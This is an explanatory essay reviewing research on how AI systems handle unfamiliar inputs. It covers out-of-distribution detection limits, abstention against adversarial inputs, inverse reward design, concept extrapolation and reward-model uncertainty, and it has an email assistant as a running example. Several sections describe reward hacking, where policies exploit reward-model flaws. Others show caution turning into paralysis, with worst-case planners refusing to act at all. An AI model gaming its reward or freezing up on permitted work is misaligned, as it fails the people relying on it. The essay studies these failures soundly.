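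A detector that learns only from familiar data also faces mathematical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, performs as close as desired to the best available detector, whatever the new cases are. They prove that no algorithm can do this if new cases can overlap with familiar ones.

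Suppose that some email messages could equally well be ordinary mail or one of the new cases. A detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on ordinary mail, and one that rejects everything makes none on new cases, but no detector can avoid both kinds of mistake on the ambiguous messages. The best compromise depends on how many new cases will arrive, and the training data contain no information about that.

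Fang and colleagues show that detection can be impossible even when new and familiar cases don't overlap. If the detector comes from a class of limited complexity and there are infinitely many possible inputs, any finite set of examples leaves too many possible boundaries between the two. They also find conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when new images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

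*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and new cases isn't enough to make detection learnable, even with no limit on the detector's complexity and as many examples as each particular problem requires. But detection becomes learnable if every new case lies more than some known distance from all the familiar ones. A nearest-neighbour detector can then accept everything within that distance of a past example and flag the rest. It provably never accepts a new case, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. Whether it works for email depends on whether the chosen features put legal notices far from newsletters.

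### Testing the detectors on the lawsuit notice

All four kinds of detector could easily miss the lawsuit notice. The assistant is 90 per cent confident that it should delete the notice, well above the 60 per cent threshold. The notice has two links and 300 words, so it might lie close to hundreds of delivery updates, in a region where past mail is dense. The models in an ensemble would disagree about it only if some had learned to go by the sender and others by lasting use. If the sender is easier to learn, they may all have learned to go by that.

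Better features would help. An assistant built on a language model can represent that the notice concerns a lawsuit, which makes it very different from any newsletter. But with features that detailed, almost every message is new in some respect. One is the first to advertise garden furniture, and another is the first to mention a strike at the parcel depot. Deciding that lawsuits matter and garden furniture doesn't requires knowing what the user cares about, which is what the assistant was trying to infer. The assistant could use general knowledge instead, since most people would want to keep a legal notice. That is sensible evidence, but it is about people in general and doesn't come from this user's 2,000 decisions.

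Novelty detection therefore works much better for the message in an unknown language than for the lawsuit notice. El-Yaniv and Wiener's method suits the notice better because it searches for rival rules that give different answers for a message, even when the message looks ordinary.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

So far the new cases have arrived by chance, but spammers and fraudsters design messages to get past a filter. A detector that works on cases that are new by chance may fail against someone who knows how it works. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that holds even against such an opponent, for a learner that may abstain. The opponent knows the training data, the trained classifier and the algorithm, and can replace any number of the new inputs with anything. The algorithm, called Rejectron, also relies on rival rules.

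1. Train a rule on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another rule that agrees with it on every training example but disagrees on more than a share ε of the new inputs. Withhold judgement wherever the two disagree.
3. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until no such rule is left.

The true rule is one of the candidates in this search. If the trained rule were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, so the search could not have ended. Rejectron never abstains on a training example. Genuine new inputs are statistically similar to the training examples, so it rarely abstains on those either.

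Suppose there are n training examples and n new inputs. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of rules, a measure of its complexity. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules that accept an interval on a line it is 2, since no interval can include two points and leave out one between them. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the share of new inputs on which the learner acts wrongly and the share of genuine inputs on which it needlessly abstains are both at most

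ε = √((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

For d = 2, n = 2,000 and δ = 5 per cent, ε is about 16 per cent. With 200,000 examples, it falls to about 2 per cent. These are worst-case limits. Halving ε takes roughly four times as much data, and the paper proves that no method can improve much on that rate.

The guarantee holds only if the true rule belongs to the class that the learner considers, the rule stays the same, and the training labels contain no noise. The rule would change, for example, if a lawsuit meant that the user had to keep messages as evidence that they used to delete. If a share η of the labels is wrong, no method can guarantee a rate of errors and abstentions below a constant times √η. If the 20 newsletters that the user kept for no visible reason count as wrong labels, η is 1 per cent of the 2,000 decisions, and the limit is a constant times 10 per cent.

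Finally, the learner must see the whole batch of new inputs, without labels, before it decides where to abstain. Otherwise the batch might be one misjudged input repeated many times, and each copy would look normal by itself. An email assistant could meet this condition by reviewing a day's mail together before deleting any. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest reviewing earlier decisions, which would work if deleted messages could be recovered.

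Rejectron would not reliably save the lawsuit notice. One wrong deletion in a batch of 2,000 messages is an error rate far below 16 per cent, so the search can end with the notice still marked for deletion. If the user's employer were sued and legal notices made up a fifth of the mail, the algorithm would have to withhold enough of them to bring the error rate below 16 per cent.

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) extends this line of work to a setting with a fixed penalty for each abstention, as in Chow's rule. Its algorithms may abstain on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail, but they aren't designed to withstand them. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting such inputs is equivalent to classifying them correctly, apart from the computing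 time and a factor of two in the size of the alteration. Researchers have often assumed that detection is easier.

Suppose a detector is robust to alterations of size r, meaning that it labels the original input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within distance r. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never abstains and is robust to alterations of size r/2. If the detector rejects an altered input, the classifier searches within r/2 of that input for something the detector accepts, and copies its label. The search always succeeds because the original lies within that distance. Whatever the search finds is at most r/2 + r/2 = r from the original, so the detector's label for it is correct. A similar argument turns a robust classifier into a robust detector.

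The search would usually take far too long to run, so the result doesn't provide a practical classifier, but it is more useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr revisited 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, although none of the papers claimed a breakthrough of that kind. Later tests had broken many of these detectors. A shortcut might still make detection easier in practice, but Tramèr argues that robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computing power, and the construction needs no extra data.

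An opponent may also want the system to abstain. Tramèr's definition counts any rejection of an altered input as a success, so a detector can be perfectly robust and still stop whenever somebody tampers with a message. Goldwasser and colleagues' Rejectron needlessly abstains on at most a share ε of genuine mail, whatever the opponent sends. But there is no such limit for the opponent's own messages, because abstaining on all of them may be the right response. If each abstention leads to a question, a user who will answer five questions a day may use up all five on junk. The assistant then needs a fallback for the lawsuit notice that doesn't depend on getting an answer, such as leaving it in the inbox.

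## Can a system extrapolate safely instead of stopping?

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that nobody will ever have perfect training data and that model splintering, where the concepts behind a preference break down, happens all the time. In the mildest cases the answer is obvious, since a car painted an unfamiliar colour is still a car. A system that stopped every time this happened would hardly ever act, so it has to extrapolate in most cases.

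People also extrapolate successfully over much greater distances. One of Armstrong's favourite examples is the extension of the declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women, which went well beyond what its authors meant. But extrapolations can also fail, and a system that commits to one reading of the evidence gets no warning when that reading is wrong. Several methods therefore keep more than one reading and search for an action that is acceptable under all of them.

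### Treating a stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The engineer has only grass and dirt paths in mind, but the robot later comes across lava. The reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

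Their solution is to treat the written reward function as evidence of what the engineer wants, given the places the engineer was thinking of. They assume that engineers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in those places. The probability that w is the true reward function, given the written one w̃, is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

w is a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass squares. φ̃ is the average amount of each feature the robot encounters in training when it follows w̃, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true weights. β measures how skilled the engineer is at writing reward functions. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function the engineer could have written, and dividing by it gives a probability. P(w) is the probability the robot assigned to w before seeing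 w̃.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over 4 squares of grass and one over 6 squares of dirt. Each square takes 1 point off the robot's score for time, and each grass square takes off 1 more if the engineer cares about grass. The engineer can write "penalise grass", which sends the robot along the dirt, or "ignore grass", which sends it across the lawn. Let β be 1.

If the engineer cares about the grass, the dirt route is worth −6 and the lawn −8. The probability that the engineer writes "penalise grass" is then e^−6 / (e^−6 + e^−8), or 88 per cent. If the engineer doesn't care, the lawn is worth −4 and the probability falls to 12 per cent. A robot that began with even odds and received "penalise grass" should therefore be 88 per cent confident that the engineer cares.

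Neither route contains lava, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. The engineer would have written the same thing whether lava was harmless or deadly, so the robot learns about grass but correctly remains as uncertain about lava as it was before. Similarly, a user who wrote "delete automated mail" before ever receiving a legal notice would probably have written the same rule whether or not they wanted to keep such notices.

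The method also helps when familiar features that agreed during training no longer do. In one experiment, two sensors identified the terrain correctly during training, but on the test map one sensor read some squares as the target and the other read them as grass. A robot that took its reward function literally went to these squares, while one that used inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

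### Planning for the worst case

If the robot maximises its average reward, its uncertainty about lava makes no difference, because it plans as if the average of the candidate reward functions were the true one. Suppose it can reach the target by crossing 2 squares of dirt and 2 of lava, or by a detour over 8 squares of dirt, and each dirt square loses it 1 point. It assigns a 97 per cent probability to lava being the same as dirt, and 3 per cent to each lava square losing it an extra 50 points. Crossing the lava is worth −4 if lava is like dirt and −104 if it is not, which averages −7. The detour is worth −8 either way, so the robot crosses the lava.

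That would be reasonable if the 3 per cent came from evidence, but it is only the robot's starting belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use risk-averse planning instead, which gives extra weight to bad possibilities. In their version, the robot picks the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −104 for the lava route and −8 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

In practice the robot can't check every candidate, so it draws a sample and plans for the worst one in it. If each candidate has a 3 per cent chance of penalising lava, a sample of 50 has about a 22 per cent chance of containing none that does. The researchers got much more robust results by taking the worst case separately for each square instead of for the whole route. Taking it for the whole route protects against every dangerous terrain only if a single sampled candidate penalises them all.

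They tested the method on simulated maps that were 5 per cent lava. The robot avoided lava even when it had no lava feature and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. It did worse when a classifier with no category for lava first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target.

A robot that avoids everything unknown also misses good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions with caution. The robot collects a batch of the environments it meets in use, then asks a person which of several reward functions works best in each one. It chooses the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Liampas reports that in small simulated worlds this method was more accurate than earlier ones and adapted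 quickly to new features. The robot meets lava before it can ask about it, so it still needs to plan cautiously until it gets an answer.

### Generating rival readings

Concept extrapolation tries to generate candidate reward functions from the data, whereas inverse reward design needs someone to supply them. The system trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled examples but rely on different features, and then either acts conservatively or asks which one people meant. Armstrong's team built a test from photographs of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. A system could sort these by expression or by word, so when it is shown smiling faces marked "sad", it should produce both classifiers as candidates.

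There are usually far more than two explanations. Armstrong describes images with one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in either digit would also sort the images. Unlabelled examples show which differences matter. If the system starts to see a zero above a one, it has a reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features. By the same logic, an email assistant would need to see automated messages of lasting value before it had reason to separate the two explanations for its user's deletions, and a single lawsuit notice might not be enough.

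*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested an algorithm for this, called ACE, on the game in which agents learned to run right and ignore the coin. The agent trained on the usual levels, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It received no rewards there but saved images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compared these with the training images and produced two hypotheses about the goal: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

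A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two. Another version showed a person a typical image for each hypothesis and had them pick the right one. It then practised on the new levels for 100,000 time steps, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
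| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

The prudent agent improved on the standard one without human help, and a single answer from a person added about 6 percentage points. ACE also worked from screen images, so it avoided the blind spot that Trinh and colleagues suspected in CoinRun agents.

These results call for some caution. ACE belongs to Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and another of the researchers worked, and the paper doesn't explain how the algorithm generates its hypotheses. The final ACE agent also practised on the new levels, while the standard agent didn't, so practice may account for some of the gain. But the paper shows the ACE agent turning back for a coin where the standard agent kept jumping against the far wall, so the ACE agent's goal had changed at least in part.

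Maximising an average can still neglect one of the hypotheses. Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two possible goals, and each hour is worth one point under the goal it serves. Every division scores the same average, including one that ignores a goal completely. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the two scores instead. An even split then scores 2 × ln 5, or about 3.2, and a split of 9 and 1 scores about 2.2. Giving nothing to one goal scores minus infinity. This works for goals that can share resources but, as Armstrong acknowledges, not for directly opposed ones. For example, if one goal requires deleting a lawsuit notice and the other requires keeping it, an assistant can't partly satisfy both.

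### Reward models that report their uncertainty

Chatbot developers can keep several readings of human intent open by training several reward models on the same human comparisons, but they then have to combine the scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual ways of combining them, using an ensemble of ten models in which eight give a high score to a suspicious reply and two don't.

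Suppose the eight give it 5 points and the two give it 0, while all ten give a plainer reply 3 points. The average for the suspicious reply is 4, so averaging selects it. Its lowest score is 0, so a worst-case rule selects the plainer one. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is 4.4 here. Subtracting half of it leaves 1.8, so the plainer reply wins again. Subtracting all of it leaves −0.4, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores and therefore hard to justify. Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special or approximate cases of one formula:

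cautious score = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is each model's score. A large β gives the average and a β close to zero gives the worst case. With β at 1, the suspicious reply scores about 1.6. A designer can therefore choose a level of caution between the average and the worst case.

These rules work only as well as the uncertainty estimates they use. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of producing such estimates, including ensembles. Each gives a range of plausible scores for every reply, and a preference counts as confident if the ranges for the two replies don't overlap. No method was consistently best. The choice and size of the underlying language model mattered most, and methods that relied on its fixed internal features worked much better if developers had already tuned it to score replies. The comparison didn't test whether better estimates lead to better chatbots.

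Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, provide some evidence that penalising unusual answers can improve the choice of replies. A language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question and a reward model picked one. With more answers available, the reward model increasingly picked ones that exploited its flaws, such as long, elaborate solutions that were wrong. The researchers trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. This network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward. They trained the network only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and also tested it on two harder sets.

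| Accuracy with 512 answers | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the harm from choosing among so many answers. On the harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. That makes sense if the reward model's scores were misleading there, but it also means that most of the benefit came from choosing typical answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead uses uncertainty to adjust the weight of unreliable rewards while training a chatbot, and also reports less exploitation of the reward model's flaws.

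### When the right reading is missing

All of these methods can fail when every explanation the system considers leads to the same wrong action. Suppose an email assistant considers three explanations for the user's deletions: the messages were automated, came from a no-reply address, or contained an unsubscribe link. If the lawsuit notice has all three features, deleting it scores best under every explanation. It therefore also scores best on the average, the worst case and the variance-penalised score, so the assistant deletes the notice.

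More evidence won't necessarily help, because in the formula for inverse reward design, a candidate reward function that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the engineer writes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by its red, green and blue values. On their maps, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the three values, penalising both lava and grass means penalising the target too. No set of weights expresses what the engineer wants, so the true reward function isn't among the candidates.

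*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states the underlying assumption that large errors in the reward occur only where uncertainty is high. This assumption fails when rival reward models make the same mistake. Yu and colleagues' method penalises unfamiliar answers directly, so it doesn't need the models to disagree. But it helps only if the case looks unfamiliar, and the lawsuit notice may not.

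Many machine-learning systems produce only one candidate reading. Armstrong considers this a bigger problem than choosing between readings. He says that if a system already treats making people happy and making videos of happy people as separate candidates, most of the problem is solved.

A crude fix is to reserve some probability for the possibility that none of these explanations is right. Suppose, as before, that asking a question carries a loss of 2, and that the assistant assumes a loss of 100 if it wrongly deletes something for a reason it hasn't thought of. If it reserves 5 per cent, the expected loss from any deletion is at least 5, so it asks about every newsletter. If it reserves 1 per cent, the expected loss from this source is only 1, which isn't enough to make it ask about the lawsuit notice. The assistant needs to reserve more for the notice than for a newsletter, which requires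 recognising that something about the notice might matter.

A different system could also look for what is missing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read a chatbot's replies during training and write penalties for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually made the chatbot worse on outside tests, but adding the penalties let it keep improving for longer. For email, a language model could suggest "unless the message has legal consequences" as an exception to test. This can supply missing explanations that are common knowledge, but not ones that only the user would know.

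### How caution becomes paralysis

Adding more explanations makes it less likely that the right one is missing, but it can also stop a worst-case planner from acting at all. Since only differences between scores are meaningful, such a planner has to compare each action with a baseline. Suppose the email assistant's baseline is doing nothing, which it always scores as zero. It will then delete a newsletter only if deletion is better than doing nothing under every explanation it considers.

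With 100 explanations, deleting the newsletter might gain 1 point under 99 of them and lose a tenth of a point under the last. The average gain is almost 1, but an assistant that judges by the worst case keeps the newsletter because of the small possible loss. If it considers enough explanations, every deletion will lose points under at least one of them, and it will never delete anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that choosing the zero point arbitrarily can have this effect, although they consider it sensible for a robot to stay put when it knows very little about what its designer wants.

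Some explanations also fit all the evidence but are absurd. In the interview with Armstrong, the host, Daniel Filan, imagines someone who wants a high bank balance until the record of all Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Nothing in the person's past behaviour rules this out. Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless there were some sign of them. He also expects many odd explanations to cancel out when a system averages over them, because equally odd ones point the other way. But if a system plans for the worst case instead, a single odd explanation can block an action. Such a system needs some way to discard far-fetched explanations first, and it may discard the correct one.

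Measures of safety alone can't distinguish a careful system from one that does nothing. In Singha's largest simulated grid, agents could collect points from traps or go to the real goal. Discounting uncertain rewards cut visits to the traps by 93.6 per cent compared with a standard agent, but an agent that never moved would have avoided them all. The average reward also fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Most of that fall was intended, because the standard agent's total included points from traps. But the goal was worth 10 points, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the cautious agent rarely reached it.

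### Caution or a question?

If the explanations disagree, the assistant should first check whether some action does little harm under any of them. Leaving the lawsuit notice in the inbox causes the user perhaps 1 point of annoyance if they wanted it gone and none if they wanted it kept. That is less than the 2 points for asking a question, so the assistant can leave the message without asking.

Asking can become better than acting cautiously when the same doubt keeps coming up. The notice may also apply to delivery updates, and keeping 30 of those just in case could lose the user 30 points, while asking one question about what the lawsuit covers would lose 2. The assistant also learns nothing by being cautious. A robot that always drives around lava never finds out whether the lava is dangerous, and an assistant that keeps every doubtful message will be just as unsure about the next one.

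Sometimes there is no cautious choice. Suppose an automated message warns that an expensive subscription will renew at midnight, and the user's past decisions fit wanting to keep it and wanting to cancel it equally well. Doing nothing lets it renew, so every option is wrong under one of these explanations. The assistant should then ask the user about the point on which the explanations disagree, just as ACE's two hypotheses became two images for a person to choose between.

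Asking the user helps little if they don't know the answer either. Hahami and colleagues mention a system that sends its most uncertain comparisons to a stronger language model, which could help if the user knows what they want but their message is unclear. If nobody can answer before the deadline, the assistant should choose the option that the user could most easily undo if it turns out to be wrong. For the subscription, that depends on whether the company gives refunds or lets people rejoin at the same price.

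## Can asking for help guarantee that a system avoids disaster?

Researchers have proved that a system can avoid disaster almost as reliably as the person it asks for help, while asking about a shrinking share of cases. The proofs rely on strong assumptions about that person, which cases count as similar, and how quickly help arrives. For inputs as varied as email, the guarantee provides almost no assurance.

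### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a standard under which a learner must, in every case, either give an accurate answer or reply "I don't know", after which it sees the right answer. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The learner may also reply "I don't know" only a limited number of times, whatever order the cases arrive in.

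In one example, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One regular picks a fight with other customers on every visit, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With three regulars, Ann, Bob and Cy, there are six possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner lists the pairs that fit everything it has seen and makes a prediction only if they all lead to the same one.

| Night | Regulars present | Pairs still possible | Learner's answer | Outcome |
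|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann and Bob | 6 | I don't know | fight |
| 2 | Ann and Cy | 2 | no fight | no fight |
| 3 | Ann | 2 | I don't know | no fight |
| 4 | Bob | 1 | fight | fight |

There was a fight on the first night, so the peacemaker was absent and must be Cy. The learner can therefore predict a quiet second night without knowing whether Ann or Bob is the troublemaker. Each "I don't know" rules out at least one possible pair of troublemaker and peacemaker, so with six pairs the learner can give that reply at most five times. With ten regulars there are 90 pairs, so it can give that reply at most 89 times, while a learner that memorised the outcome for each group separately might need to give it 1,024 times.

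El-Yaniv and Wiener's method also acts only where all the remaining rules agree, but its limit on abstentions holds only if new cases are statistically similar to past ones. The limit here holds even if an opponent picks the cases. Both methods need the true rule to be on the list.

Noise slows learning. Suppose a user keeps some newsletters at random, and the assistant has to estimate how often. Getting within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes about 740 answers, according to Li and colleagues' formula.

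Even without noise, a learner that must never be wrong may need to ask a huge number of questions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, describe a problem that is easy to adapt to email. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 automated senders matters to the user. A learner that must never delete an important message has to ask about each new sender until it finds the one that matters, which could take 1,023 questions. If the learner may make one mistake, it can delete messages without asking until it deletes one from the important sender, and it then knows which sender matters.

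Sayedi and colleagues prove that with N candidate rules, allowing one mistake reduces the maximum number of questions from N − 1 to about √(2N). For 1,024 rules, the maximum falls from 1,023 to about 45. The learner follows the majority of the rules whenever only a few disagree. If the majority is wrong, only those few remain as candidates. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the mistake is losing a newsletter, but in the example the one mistake deletes the only message that matters.

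Li and colleagues describe an agent that treats "I don't know" as a reason to explore. It repeatedly travels through a network in which one route costs 12 and another 13. An agent that guesses the unknown costs after one trip may estimate 14 for the cheaper route and never try it. Their agent recognises that it can't work out the cost, provisionally assumes that it is low and takes the route. This is sensible if the worst outcome is a wasted trip, but if an unknown action could end in disaster, the agent needs somebody who can tell it what to do instead.

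### Multiplying the chances

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a series of cases. In each case, the agent can act or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step, given that none has happened so far.

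Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Regret compares this chance with the mentor's:

regret = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − agent's chance

Most theories of learning by trial and error require only that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, so a thousand crashes in a million journeys could meet that standard. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to shrink towards zero as the planned run gets longer. An agent can achieve this because a longer run allows it more questions overall, so it can be stricter from the start about which cases it treats as familiar.

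The agent never observes the payoffs, since in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply them to other cases. The paper assumes what it calls local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here, m(x) is the mentor's action in case x, μ is the payoff, and L is a fixed number. In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in this one. If L is 0.5 and the cases are 0.01 apart, copying adds at most half a percentage point to the risk.

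### Why a few questions are not enough

Even with a perfect mentor and local generalization, an agent that asks about a share of cases that shrinks towards zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues place cases at random on a line from 0 to 1 and divide the line into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is completely safe. The other action is also safe at the section's edges but becomes slightly risky towards the middle.

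Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization, so asking about one section gives the agent no information about the others. It has to guess in every section it hasn't asked about, and on average it is wrong half the time.

Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. Each wrong action adds at most 0.005 per cent to the risk of catastrophe, and half that on average. An agent that asks 100 questions must guess in at least 9,900 sections, so it takes the wrong action about 495,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million, while the mentor's is 100 per cent.

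The proof works only if the number of sections is neither too small nor too large. With only 100, the agent could ask about all of them. With a million, each wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent that was always wrong would still have about a 78 per cent chance of survival. The proof multiplies the number of questions by the number of steps and takes the square root of the result, which gives the 10,000 sections above.

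An agent that asked 100,000 questions would do much better. The same formula gives about 316,000 sections, and the agent's chance of survival is about 76 per cent. But if the share of cases it asks about keeps falling as runs get longer, its worst-case chance of survival falls to zero.

### Following a policy and checking for precedents

The proof works because the mentor's policy can switch between actions any number of times. For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. If the cases cannot be too concentrated in one small region, it is enough for the class to have a finite VC dimension, the complexity measure used in Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee. If an opponent can choose every case exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement. For example, the class of rules of the form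 "delete every message longer than a certain length" has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Draw up a finite list of policies that approximates the class, and give each policy a weight.
2. At randomly chosen moments, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight and see which action it proposes.
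4. Look for a similar past case in which the mentor chose that same action. If there is one within a set distance, take the action. If not, ask.

This algorithm also checks what the mentor did in similar past cases, which an ordinary novelty detector does not do. If the email assistant proposes to delete a message but the user kept every similar one, the assistant asks the user first, no matter how familiar the message looks.

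Updating the weights limits how often the agent makes mistakes, and the check for a precedent limits how much risk each mistake adds. Multiplying the two gives the limit on regret. If T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions, meaning the number of features that describe each case, then leaving out constants and logarithms gives

regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions ≈ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

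The table applies these formulas to a run of a million steps.

| Dimensions | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.4% | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 27% | 0.5 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 87% | 0.9 | 970,000 |

In one dimension, the agent is almost as safe as its mentor and asks for help in a tenth of cases. In ten dimensions, it asks in nearly three quarters of cases and may still be 50 percentage points less likely than the mentor to avoid disaster. The omitted factors make this worse. Restoring the logarithm alone multiplies the bound on regret by about 14, which puts it well above 1 in ten dimensions. Because regret can never exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing.

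Cases with many features are rarely close together. Ten past cases are enough to cover a line at intervals of 0.1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes 10 billion. The algorithm therefore has to accept less and less similar precedents. By the simplified formula, reducing regret to 0.01 in ten dimensions would take 10^42 steps. Someone who gets 100 emails a day needs 27 years to receive a million, and even in one dimension they would have to answer about ten questions a day.

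Language models usually represent a text as hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the guarantee has little practical value for an assistant that uses those numbers to measure similarity. A real system could do much better than these worst-case limits, especially if messages differ in only a few ways that matter, but someone would have to identify those differences before relying on the guarantee.

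### When actions change what happens next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of cases, and the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to agents that must also achieve another goal, in environments where actions affect later situations and nobody can reset the agent.

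A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Under some definitions of regret, an agent that ends up in Hell is counted as performing perfectly from then on, because none of its actions there make any difference. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent in Hell is counted as having lost almost all of that reward.

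The proof again has the agent follow a learned policy and ask about unfamiliar cases. Since the agent never observes payoffs, its behavior doesn't depend on them. A guarantee that it avoids catastrophe therefore covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One such definition includes ending up in worse situations than the mentor would. An agent that avoids this also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

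Total regret and the number of questions now both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). If each step can earn at most 1 point, then over a million steps the agent loses about 0.03 points per step in one dimension and 0.53 in ten. Plaut and colleagues call the growth "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with past data could greatly improve the limits. The email assistant already has 2,000 past decisions, which could save it many questions about newsletters but few about legal notices.

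### When there is nobody to ask

Providing a human supervisor for every AI system may be impractical, and help can arrive too late. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers an agent that has no mentor but can safely abstain, which always scores exactly 0. If it acts, it follows a policy it already has, which scores at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent starts with one thoroughly familiar case in which acting is worthwhile. The score for acting changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases. The agent sees a noisy score when it acts but learns nothing by abstaining.

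Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can make the expected loss infinite if very unfamiliar cases are common enough that the average distance from the familiar case is infinite.

However, when every case is very unfamiliar, an agent can be sure of avoiding disaster only by always abstaining, which means it never does anything useful. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, every case is 1,000 units from the familiar one, and L is 1. Acting might score 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the agent can find out which only by acting. If it never acts, it misses 1,000 points if acting is good, but if it acts even once, it loses 999 if acting is bad. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero when all cases are this unfamiliar.

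When some cases are closer to the familiar one, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around it and divides the region into small cells. It acts in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm, then abstains in that cell from then on. Outside the region it always abstains. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, which is about 14 for a million steps, so mistakes inside the region can be bad, but only up to a limit.

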